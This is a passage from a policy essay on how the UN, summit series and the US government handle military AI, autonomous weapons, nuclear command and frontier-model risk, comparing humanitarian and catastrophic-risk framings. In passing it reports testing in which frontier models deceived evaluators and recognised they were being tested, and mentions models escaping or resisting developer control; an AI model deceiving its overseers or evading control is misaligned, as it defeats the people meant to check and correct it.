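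(Not every official record is reliable on such points. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) lists China and Russia as additional sponsors of the resolution, although China abstained on it and Russia voted against. This is almost certainly a clerical error.)

The American switch needs a different explanation from India's, because the sponsors were asking for less in 2025 than in 2024. The administration in Washington had changed, and the reasons the new one gave concerned another resolution, on AI in the military domain, which covers everything from logistics and intelligence to targeting. When the Assembly first voted on that resolution, in December 2024, 159 states were in favour, including the United States, two were against and five abstained. In the December 2025 plenary vote, 167 states were in favour, five were against and five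 abstained. The United States voted against, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

The resolution's main practical effect was a three-day exchange of views in Geneva in June 2026, which Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, called the first such gathering under UN auspices. The American delegation nevertheless saw the resolution as the start of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links this objection to President Trump's wish to win a race for AI dominance and to technology executives' claims that even mild international controls threaten their work.

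This is useful evidence about crowding out, because a government that thought the UN should prioritize either extinction or drones over the other could have said so here. The United States objected to international control of AI in general. That objection would also apply to an agreement on testing frontier models, and Trump used it against that kind of agreement in September 2026. The US government opposes both camps, and neither would gain its support by abandoning the other.

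Russia has opposed the weapons resolution every year for narrower reasons. It prefers to keep the subject inside the CCW, where it can block a result.

### AI and the order to launch nuclear weapons

On 1 December 2025, the same day as that year's weapons vote, the Assembly also adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control includes the satellites, radars, computers, communication links and people through which leaders learn of a possible attack, decide what to do, and transmit a launch order.

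Supporters of such a resolution worry about two kinds of failure. The first is that an army might let software launch missiles without a human decision, though no nuclear-armed state says it wants this. The second, which is more likely, is that a person stays formally in charge but has to rely on software. For example, a program that sorts satellite data might report forty incoming missiles, with 97 per cent confidence, when the president has ten minutes to decide. The president would still give the order, but nobody would have time to find a mistake in the program's report.

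Mexico proposed the text, in which states demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. They did not demand that armies keep AI out of these systems. They also did not specify how much time or information a leader must have, so it is unclear whether the president in the example would have been in control.

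The committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In the plenary, 118 states voted for it, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The weapons resolution received 46 more votes in favor the same morning.

| Vote on nuclear command | Vote on autonomous weapons | States |
|---|---|---|
| Against | Against | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
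| Against | Abstained | Argentina |
| Against | Neither against nor abstaining | Central African Republic, France, United Kingdom |
| Abstained | Abstained | China |
| Abstained | Neither against nor abstaining | India, Pakistan |

At least 96 states, about half the UN's membership, voted for both resolutions. Of the UN's 193 members, 29 did not vote for the weapons resolution (six voted against, seven abstained and sixteen did not vote). Seven of those 29 did not vote for the nuclear resolution either: Argentina, China and the five states in the table's first row. So at most 22 of the 118 states that voted for the nuclear resolution could have done so without also voting for the weapons resolution.

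One large group of governments supports action on both civilian harm and catastrophe, but many of them have no nuclear weapons and no industry that builds autonomous weapons, and they support most disarmament texts that come before them. On the same morning, 119 states voted for the resolution on the treaty banning nuclear weapons and 118 voted for the resolution on nuclear command. The similar totals could be a coincidence, but the most likely explanation is that states were largely repeating their positions in an old argument about nuclear weapons and that AI changed few minds.

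RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against the resolution or abstained. Six of the nine voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, likewise describes the main division as between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

France and the United Kingdom support the weapons resolution but opposed the one on nuclear command in 2025. Both have hosted summits on AI, and the British one, at Bletchley Park, was the first that governments held on the safety of frontier models. If a vote on nuclear command measured concern about catastrophic AI, both countries should have supported the resolution early. In 2022 they had joined the United States in promising to keep human control over all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear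 weapons, so their opposition in 2025 can't have meant that they wanted machines to make those decisions.

States that opposed the resolution may have objected to what accompanied its promise of human control over nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and a government that relies on such weapons has reason to avoid endorsing that. It might also not want other states to tell it how to run its most secret systems. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones for protection, did cite a concern about AI. It abstained in the committee because of the balance between the technology's opportunities and risks, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of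 Nuclear Weapon Systems*, which reposts a Japanese broadcaster's report.

People from both camps outside government took an interest in the resolution. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, called it important. The broadcaster asked Daniel Holz, a physicist who runs the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, for his opinion. He called AI in nuclear command a terrifying possibility and feared that it was in some sense inevitable without strong pressure against it. Nuclear command is probably the military subject on which the two camps agree most easily, because humanitarian campaigners concerned about civilian casualties and researchers concerned about the end of civilisation can want the same rule.

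Still, none of these resolutions covers the main danger raised in letters about extinction, a frontier model that its own developers cannot stop. A government's vote on nuclear command is almost no guide to how it would respond to a proposed limit on training such models.

### Experts and governments in the Security Council

The Security Council has 15 members, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto its decisions. It held debates on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. Governments have to give reasons in a debate, unlike in a vote, but they may choose those reasons because they sound good.

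Here, a speaker counts as using the humanitarian framing if they raised humanitarian law, civilians in war, or human control over weapons. A speaker counts as using the catastrophic risk framing if they raised human extinction, losing control of AI, or the use of AI for mass killing. Some speakers used both framings and some used neither. The selection below includes speakers from several regions and shows the range of views, but not how common each was.

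Two experts briefed the Security Council in July 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI systems keep turning out to have abilities their makers had not foreseen, and that a system good at biology might help somebody make a biological weapon. He wanted governments to learn to test such systems themselves instead of relying on companies. He used the catastrophic risk framing and hardly mentioned the law of war. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences used both framings, warning of a risk of human extinction and asking that people keep control of weapons that use AI.

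Governments raised different concerns in the Security Council. Mozambique's ambassador said that states should negotiate a treaty if credible evidence emerged that AI posed an existential risk. Ecuador's ambassador was more worried about the robotisation of war and rejected lethal autonomous weapons. China's ambassador wanted humanity to be able to press a pause button at critical moments, and the American representative said that military AI must answer to a human chain of command. The Russian representative did not frame AI as a matter of humanitarian law or catastrophic risk, and doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss it.

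The experts at the December 2024 briefing were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University. LeCun, who has long dismissed fears that AI will escape human control, argued for free and open models that many countries could build on. Li argued for public investment in research and for international cooperation. Neither focused on extinction or humanitarian law.

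The Council's presidency passes to a different member each month, and the president has a large say in who gives the briefings. Choosing two other experts could have reversed the impression each debate gave, so the debates don't show that experts had become less worried in the meantime. The United Kingdom held the presidency in July 2023, four months before its own summit on AI safety, and the United States held it in December 2024. South Korea held it in September 2025, when one of the two experts, Yoshua Bengio, did warn about catastrophic risks. The other, Yejin Choi of Stanford, was more concerned that a few companies and countries would control the technology and leave everyone else waiting.

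In September 2025, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, connected the two framings more closely than most by treating the same drones as a threat to civilians and a possible cause of nuclear war. He said that AI lowers the threshold for using force and leaves less time for diplomacy. He cited the fighting between India and Pakistan that May, in which he said one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. He also wanted to prohibit weapons that operate without meaningful human control.

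The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, thought the Council should take on AI as it had taken on nuclear weapons and peacekeeping. Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, talked about superintelligence. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The American delegation made the same objection in the General Assembly's committee about six weeks later.

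When a diplomat tells the Council that people must stay in control, this commits the government to very little, as later votes show. China asked for a pause button in 2023 but abstained two years later on a resolution on human control over nuclear command. Pakistan abstained on the same resolution after its minister had described a route from autonomous weapons to nuclear war. The United States praised human command of military AI under one president and voted against all three military AI resolutions under the next.

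### One speaker with both arguments

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has used both framings from early on. In the July 2023 debate, he told the Security Council that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. In the same speech, he called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026, a deadline he and the ICRC's president repeated that October.

Guterres varies how he combines the two camps' arguments to suit the occasion. UN News' *At UK's AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) reports that at Bletchley Park, a meeting about frontier models, he wanted global oversight to be based on the UN Charter and full respect for human rights. Many of the organisations that complained about the summit would have agreed. In the Security Council's September 2025 debate, he sounded more like a letter about extinction, saying that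 "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm". But his next sentence was about people keeping authority over life-and-death decisions, according to Eastern Mirror's *UN chief stresses need to ensure human control of AI* (2025), so he seems to have been referring, at least in part, to who decides to fire weapons.

His speeches in the second half of 2026 show the range:

| Date and audience | On weapons and civilians | On extreme or frontier risks | Main request |
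|---|---|---|---|
| 6 July, UN dialogue on AI governance, Geneva | "Killer robots" are "morally repugnant" | This may be the last generation able to set terms with machines | A legal ban on such weapons; shared ways of testing AI |
| 16 September, press conference, New York | Human dignity at the centre of AI rules | "Runaway" AI is an existential threat | A coordinated global effort |
| Week of 16 November, CCW conference, Geneva | Even war has limits | None reported | Negotiations on a binding instrument |
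| 23 November, summit on AI safety, Bridgetown | None reported | Powerful systems need independent evaluation | A global framework within a year |
| 24 November, Security Council, New York | AI must not become an alibi for avoiding accountability | AI in nuclear command; common baselines for frontier AI | Both of the November requests |

In Geneva in July, Guterres complained that companies were running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent", according to the official text, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Consent is an idea from human rights and medical ethics, but he applied it to a technology that even its builders can't keep up with. L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance* quotes his demand to ban killer robots, which he said take a life "without human control and judgment". A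 little later he discussed how humanity and machines would coexist, without explaining how the two subjects were connected. Perhaps he thought the connection was obvious.

Guterres told a large AI conference in Shanghai the same month that the technology was humanity's greatest opportunity of the century and could become one of its greatest risks, according to UN News' *Guterres* (2026). His main worry was that a handful of countries and companies would control it and that inequality would grow. He gave little prominence to either humanitarian law or catastrophic risk. Poorer countries hold a majority in the General Assembly, and for many of their governments access to AI matters more than either camp's fears.

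Guterres used his strongest language about catastrophe at the September press conference. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called runaway AI an existential threat, along with climate change and worsening inequality. Few people who study extinction would list inequality among the ways humanity could end. Guterres was evidently using "existential" to mean extremely serious, so his use of the word for AI is weak evidence that he expects it to kill everyone.

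He then noted that a growing number of people who build AI were raising the alarm and that some wanted a pause. He argued that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify. This is close to the reasoning behind FLI's campaigns since 2023. It is also a criticism of any plan that depends on one responsible company stopping first.

### The requests of November 2026

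In November Guterres made his two main requests within about a week. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that he made the first in a video message to the CCW's Review Conference. He used the language of humanitarian law, saying that even war has limits and asking for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to nearly the same words on the conference's last night, and they were dropped.

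Two days after the conference ended, at the summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, the UN chief asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI's risks. Xinhua reports that he wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and openness about serious incidents and near misses. In aviation, airlines and investigators share reports of near misses so that others can avoid them. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

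He wanted law that forbids some things outright for weapons, but for frontier AI he wanted shared methods and an overseer, which might never forbid anything. He may consider autonomous weapons the clearer wrong. Another possible reason is that governments have spent more than a decade defining autonomous weapons and only a few years arguing about frontier models, so there is less in frontier AI that they could prohibit precisely.

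The next day, 24 November, the UN Secretary-General raised both issues at the Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he started with frontier AI and the need for common baselines, then turned to the companies. He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments made the manufacturers answer for their products. On the risks for peace and security, he began with the battlefield, where algorithms were reportedly helping to choose targets. He called putting AI into nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe", then repeated his call for urgent negotiations on autonomous weapons.

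The speech's unifying theme is accountability. Humanitarian lawyers ask who will answer for the family in the truck, and Guterres asked the same about the companies that build frontier models. A law that made developers answerable might serve both camps, for example by requiring them to keep records that investigators could use after a wrongful strike or after a model had escaped its controls. But the two cases differ in practice. After a wrongful strike, a court might hear the survivors, whereas people who fear extinction want to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody to hold accountable.

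The timing suggests that frontier AI had not displaced weapons on his agenda. Three days earlier, the CCW had failed to agree on treaty negotiations. That gave him a good excuse to move on to a more fashionable subject, but he kept asking for a treaty. The new framework did have a deadline, however, while reports of his November speeches no longer mention one for the weapons treaty. His old deadline for the treaty could no longer be met, which may explain its absence better than a change of priorities does.

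Public speeches can't settle which of the two he cares about more. A Secretary-General's staff draft the text, he has to address each audience's own subject, and he can easily add a paragraph on autonomous weapons to a speech about AI. The limits on his time, staff and bargaining power show in which foreign ministers he telephones, how many officials work on each subject, and what he would concede to a large power in private to get one of the two agreements. A researcher could learn more about whether one subject crowds out the other from his diary and the UN's staffing plans than from all his speeches.

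In 2024 the American delegation voted for the weapons resolution after helping to keep treaty negotiations out of the text. Anyone who saw only the roll call would have counted the delegation as a supporter.

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not see either request through. His successor will take office with about eleven months left on the one-year deadline for frontier AI.

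## What international meetings are allowed to discuss

Guterres called killer robots "morally repugnant" when he opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, although governments had limited the meeting to civilian AI. Under such a limit, one camp can hardly take agenda time from the other, because governments set the agenda before either camp arrived. Other AI meetings have similar limits, so the camps may work separately simply because governments keep their subjects separate.

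Governments have divided AI into civilian and military. Humanitarian law is about war, so it falls on the military side, but the catastrophic risk camp has concerns on both sides. It worries about commercial models escaping their developers' control, which is a civilian matter, and about software that helps a president decide whether to launch nuclear missiles, which is a military one.

### How the General Assembly drew the line

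In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote a US-promoted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), that phrase "refers to artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain".

That December, governments set the opposite limit in the UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), which "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". According to UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, it was the Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which states had previously discussed in smaller groups outside the UN. Governments asked the Secretary-General to collect opinions from states, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, focusing on "areas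 other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". The CCW was already discussing those weapons. The UN therefore has separate talks on civilian AI, autonomous weapons, and other military uses of AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that publishes a yearly report on AI's opportunities and risks but may not prescribe policy. The other is the Global Dialogue, a meeting of governments and others that lasts up to two days a year. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the activities of both to "the non-military domain" and excludes AI for military purposes.

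Diplomats tightened this clause during negotiations. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the non-military domain only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. The next draft said that the resolution itself "does not touch" military AI. A panel member could still have argued that this limited the resolution and not the panel's research. By 17 July, another draft had closed that gap by extending the limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The drafts don't identify the governments that wanted the change. Some may have wanted to keep scientists away from their armies, and others may have wanted to protect the CCW from a rival.

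The limit applies even though one of the panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, signed FLI's letter against autonomous weapons. The other co-chair, Maria Ressa, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Their panel can report that a model deceives the people testing it, but it cannot report on whether an army should let that model choose targets.

It is also unclear when a general-purpose model becomes military. Both 2024 resolutions cover the whole life cycle of AI and list the same eleven stages, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. But a company may design, train and evaluate a model before it knows whether an army will buy it. During those stages, the model might come under the civilian resolution or under both, and neither text gives a rule for deciding.

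Governments also ask for different things from civilian and military AI. In the General Assembly's civilian resolution, they encouraged "predictability, reliability and understandability" in AI that makes or supports decisions affecting its users, such as a program that assesses loans. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed predictability and reliability from the CCW's text on autonomous weapons. The United States had promoted both properties for civilian AI, but by then it had a different president, and the CCW text might have become the basis of a treaty, whereas the Assembly's resolution was only a recommendation.

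### Weapons at the first Global Dialogue

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Assembly had set seven topics, among them human rights, the digital divide, and "robust human oversight" of AI. At the United Nations press briefing *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs said they had grouped the seven topics into four sessions.

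In his opening speech, Guterres listed four priorities (safety, red lines, capacity and transparency) before he turned to weapons. He acknowledged that the meeting was about civilian AI but said that "AI does not respect that line", because the same models and chips had moved onto the battlefield. He spent no more than a minute or two on weapons, but they made the headline of the UN's own news report, Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. A speaker with enough authority can evidently raise weapons at a meeting limited to civilian AI and get publicity for the subject, but the speech gave delegates no power to negotiate about it.

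Other speakers kept closer to the mandate. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a facilitator opened the session on safe AI by comparing national AI rules to electrical plugs, which differ between countries but work with adapters. The session's Costa Rican co-chair proposed shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. At the press briefing, none of the three journalists who asked questions mentioned weapons. When one asked what kept the organisers awake at night, the Assembly's president and the Estonian co-chair both talked about protecting children.

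Catastrophic risk fitted the mandate better than weapons did. According to Johnson, the panel had warned before the meeting that malicious people might use AI to do "catastrophic harm", or that AI might do it on its own. Bengio told delegates about tests in which frontier models could deceive people and recognise that they were being tested. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) add in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel found reliable methods of control lagging behind the growing abilities of AI agents. The catastrophic risk camp therefore had official scientific support at the meeting, while the only support for the humanitarian camp was part of one speech.

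This didn't turn into agreement among governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw positions converging: AI's promise for development, unequal access to AI, human rights (especially children's), and the need for international cooperation. Neither autonomous weapons nor loss of control is among them.

Development was the stronger competitor for both camps. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the meeting, only governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Even human rights divided the participants. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, notes that the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. It also finds that participants' statements offered "very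 little in terms of a relevant forum" for preventing AI from endangering peace or security.

Civil society groups, unlike governments, were willing to put both camps' demands in one list, and they tried to get them into the official summary. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* says several coalitions asked the co-chairs to include red lines against using AI for lethal force and against AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats worse. They also wanted to prohibit mass biometric surveillance and social scoring. They appealed to the 2024 resolution on trustworthy AI, although governments had defined such AI as non-military. The groups may have thought the definition mistaken, or read it narrowly.

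### Bletchley and The Hague

Outside the UN, governments hold one series of summits on AI in general and another on military AI. The general series began at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The military series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in February 2023 and continued in Seoul and Spain. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) compares how the two series work, using public documents, interviews and Natorski's own attendance at REAIM.

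| | AI summits | REAIM summits |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The most advanced general-purpose models at first, then a wider range of subjects | Military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons |
| Who attends | Governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society | About 80 governments, with the same kinds of other participants |
| Civil society's voice | Ad hoc, at the host government's invitation | Takes part in debates, but governments negotiate the text |
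| Risks named | At Bletchley: cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and possible "catastrophic" harm | In the expert report behind the 2026 text: breaches of international law and AI that could authorise nuclear strikes |
| Who endorses the text | Governments only | Governments only |

More than 2,000 people took part in the first REAIM summit, but the Dutch government had prepared and negotiated the joint text before it began. South Korea drafted the next summit's text after consulting other governments. Natorski concludes that governments have the decisive say in both the REAIM and Bletchley series, even when many others attend. Civil society groups had complained of being excluded from Bletchley, but taking part in a REAIM debate would not have let them change the outcome either.

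REAIM presents itself as open to "all stakeholders". Researchers at SIPRI contrast it with the CCW, where some states have tried to exclude campaigners from certain sessions, but they add that the comparison may be unfair because REAIM has no authority to make law. Governments therefore have less to lose by listening to campaigners at REAIM than at the CCW.

The humanitarian campaign had another forum available from the start. *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) describes how participants at a meeting in The Hague, including the United States, favoured voluntary measures that would let armies use AI responsibly. About a week later, officials from nearly every Latin American and Caribbean country met in Costa Rica, with Stop Killer Robots present, and called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. Both groups discussed military matters and appealed to humanitarian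 law, but they disagreed over whether to make new law, so separating civilian from military AI did not bring the humanitarian camp into one forum.

REAIM brings some of the two camps' concerns together. The Netherlands and South Korea, its first hosts, launched the UN resolution on military AI, which covers humanitarian concerns, biased data, arms races and escalation. The 2026 REAIM text, *Pathways to Action*, drew on a report by an expert commission that wanted military AI to comply with international law and wanted to bar AI from ever authorising nuclear strikes. People worried about either civilians or nuclear war could have supported that report.

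The governments that mattered most did not support the text. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed the 2024 text. China had endorsed the first declaration, in 2023, but not the 2024 one. Hiebert blames competition for military advantage and a desire for unrestricted access to AI weapons. His article is an opinion piece, and nothing in it suggests that these governments refused because they preferred to work on extinction or runaway AI.

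Governments have also disagreed at the civilian summits. Natorski counts 28 participants that backed the Bletchley declaration, including the United States, China, India and the European Union. By the Paris summit in February 2025, the series had moved away from its original subject. More than 60 countries endorsed the Paris statement, but the United States refused, as did the United Kingdom, which had hosted the Bletchley summit. Both objected to the statement's references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI.

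A smaller group returned to safety with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries, including France and Canada, signed it alongside ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The catastrophic risk camp has long asked for stronger versions of both promises, but neither would stop an army from using a drone to hunt trucks.

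### What separation gains and costs

States agree more easily on texts that exclude military AI. The General Assembly adopted its resolutions on trustworthy AI and on the scientific panel without a vote, whereas some states voted against its resolution on military AI both times it came up. China endorsed the civilian texts at Bletchley and Paris but refused the last two REAIM texts on military AI. But the Assembly's civilian resolutions required little of states, which may explain part of the consensus. The United States also refused both the Paris statement and the 2026 REAIM text, so excluding military AI was not enough to secure its endorsement.

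The two camps also have different expertise. A lawyer who can judge whether a strike is proportionate may know nothing about testing a model for biological knowledge, and governments send officials from different ministries. Even civilian experts struggle to agree on terms. Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys told the Geneva session on safe AI that "transparency" in one international standard means an explainable model, while in the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. Adding armies would make it harder to reconcile such definitions. SIPRI's researchers make a similar argument about the CCW, where states needed years to develop a working description of autonomous weapons. They warn that bringing in software that only advises commanders could force the talks to start over.

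Having several forums also offers some protection, because work in one can continue when another fails. The CCW produced a weak mandate in November 2026, but Guterres still asked governments for a framework on frontier AI that month.

The best argument against separating civilian and military AI in international talks is that companies sell the same models to civilians and armies. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise patients' records, and an army uses the same model to summarise intelligence about possible targets. If the model invents details when its sources conflict, a doctor may give the wrong drug and a commander may bomb the wrong house. The UN's scientific panel is allowed to study the hospital's mistake but not the army's, although the same defect causes both. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons may also miss the army's mistake, because a program that only summarises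 intelligence does not select and attack targets itself. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes the UN's separate exchange on military AI as a new forum. That exchange could take up the army's mistake, but its delegates would have no mandate to discuss the hospital's. Legislators in the EU and elsewhere have written similar divisions into their laws.

Holding separate meetings on the two camps' subjects takes up campaigners' staff time. To follow both subjects in 2026, an organisation would have had to send people to at least seven meetings: the REAIM summit, the New Delhi summit, two sessions of the GGE, the June exchange on military AI, the July Dialogue and the CCW's Review Conference. FLI can afford this more easily than the small secretariat of Stop Killer Robots. Groups with little money have trouble attending at all. After the Dialogue, civil society groups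 asked for help with visas for participants from poorer countries and for at least two weeks' notice of who would speak, according to CADE.

None of this shows that separating civilian from military AI caused a loss. SIPRI's researchers describe the risks of duplicated effort and wasted resources, but they were writing about the number of forums for weapons talks and measured neither. Showing a loss would require evidence that a campaign missed a useful meeting because its staff were at another, or that governments would have accepted a proposal if the mandate had allowed it.

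The red lines that civil society groups proposed after the Dialogue offer the closest thing to a test of whether the limit to civilian AI kept lethal force out of the agreement. The groups wanted to prohibit AI for lethal force and AI that helps people make biological weapons, and the co-chairs' four areas of agreement include neither prohibition. The limit is an obvious explanation for the first omission, but the mandate left room to discuss the second, since criminals could misuse a civilian model to make such weapons. Governments might therefore have left out the prohibition on lethal force even without the limit.

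Separate agendas can also draw on the same budget. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the panel and the Dialogue "within existing resources", so some UN staff time had to come from other work. The resolution does not specify which offices should give up time, but if it came from disarmament, the civilian bodies took staff time from the weapons talks. The weapons talks already had more meeting time, with ten days a year for the GGE compared with at most two for the Dialogue.

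Governments may reconsider the terms of both civilian bodies at the Assembly session that starts in September 2027. A majority could then lift their restriction to civilian AI, but it would risk losing the consensus on which they were founded.

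## National and European policy documents

Governments that separate civilian from military AI at international meetings usually separate them at home too. A defence ministry writes the rules for weapons, and another part of government deals with the companies that build advanced models. If concern about extreme risk displaces concern about civilians, governments with the strictest policies on advanced AI would tend to resist strict rules on weapons.

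Policy documents show what a government has told the public and its own staff, but not whether the staff complied. Blanchard and Goussac found that governments rarely express some considerations in multilateral debate, and policy documents may leave these out too.

### The American directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then the US deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, a month after seven organisations founded the campaign against killer robots. As of March 2026, the directive's latest update was from January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

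That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners ask for meaningful human control, but the Pentagon wrote "judgment" instead and did not define "appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018) criticised the 2012 version for the same gap. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, still found no clear definition.

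If the US Army wanted the drone that hunts for trucks, three senior officials would have to approve it before formal development and again before soldiers could use it. Testers would have to try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the drone could not complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it would have to stop or request further instructions. Operators would need a clear procedure for switching off its functions, and relevant staff would have to be able to audit and explain its technology.

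None of these rules limits the drone's targets to tanks or its flight to twenty minutes, so the officials could still approve the drone. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 update, told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including automatic defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision.

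Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. It does not cover police, border guards or the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. The organisation also wanted the department to limit its use of waivers and make its reviews transparent.

Parts of the directive address the catastrophic risk camp's concerns. One of the department's ethical principles for AI requires its systems to be "governable", meaning that people can detect unintended consequences and deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The senior officials must also review an approved weapon again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, missions or targets. The Geneva text of September 2026 lacked such a provision, as France complained.

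The directive also requires traceability, reliability and explainability, which delegates removed from the Geneva text under pressure from Washington and others. American officials therefore had no objection in principle to testing weapons for these properties.

### Frontier models for the armed forces

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the annual review is meant to keep up with rapid changes in AI. The deadline fell on 3 September, the day the chair in Geneva presented his shortened draft. The directive's 2023 text therefore shows American policy before the rewrite and may be a poor guide to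 what followed.

The memorandum covers both frontier models and autonomous weapons, which most governments treat separately. In it, Trump ordered agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to national security staff "without delay" and to update the rules on autonomous weapons. He addressed how the government uses frontier models, but not which models companies may train. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

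Some of its vocabulary resembles that of AI safety researchers who fear runaway AI. It requires agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to give priority to research on these properties. A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and correct it when necessary, and steerable if they can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives.

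The memorandum addresses a different risk, which is that a company or adversary could disable a system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The person who might lose control is a commander whose supplier switches off the software. This is a third meaning of "control", besides a soldier's control over a weapon and humanity's control over advanced AI. The memorandum does not mention a model that resists its own developers.

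Humanitarian concerns get even less space. Trump wrote that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", and did not mention civilian deaths again. He made commanders and agency heads accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, but these mainly protect Americans and would not help the family in the truck find out who was responsible. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

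The claim about precision predates Trump's second term. Klare reported that Bonnie Jenkins, a senior Biden administration official, argued in 2023 that AI would make force more accurate and so better protect civilians. That year the United States published a voluntary declaration on military AI, based partly on the directive. Both administrations presented more precise weapons as a humanitarian measure, though Biden's also asked other states to endorse principles for using them.

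Trump's memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance, which Biden issued in October 2024. A framework accompanying Biden's memorandum had prohibited agencies from removing people from decisions critical to the use of nuclear weapons, and from several uses of AI that threatened civil rights. Replacing the guidance removed written protections that mattered to each camp, although other American policies on nuclear command may still require a human decision.

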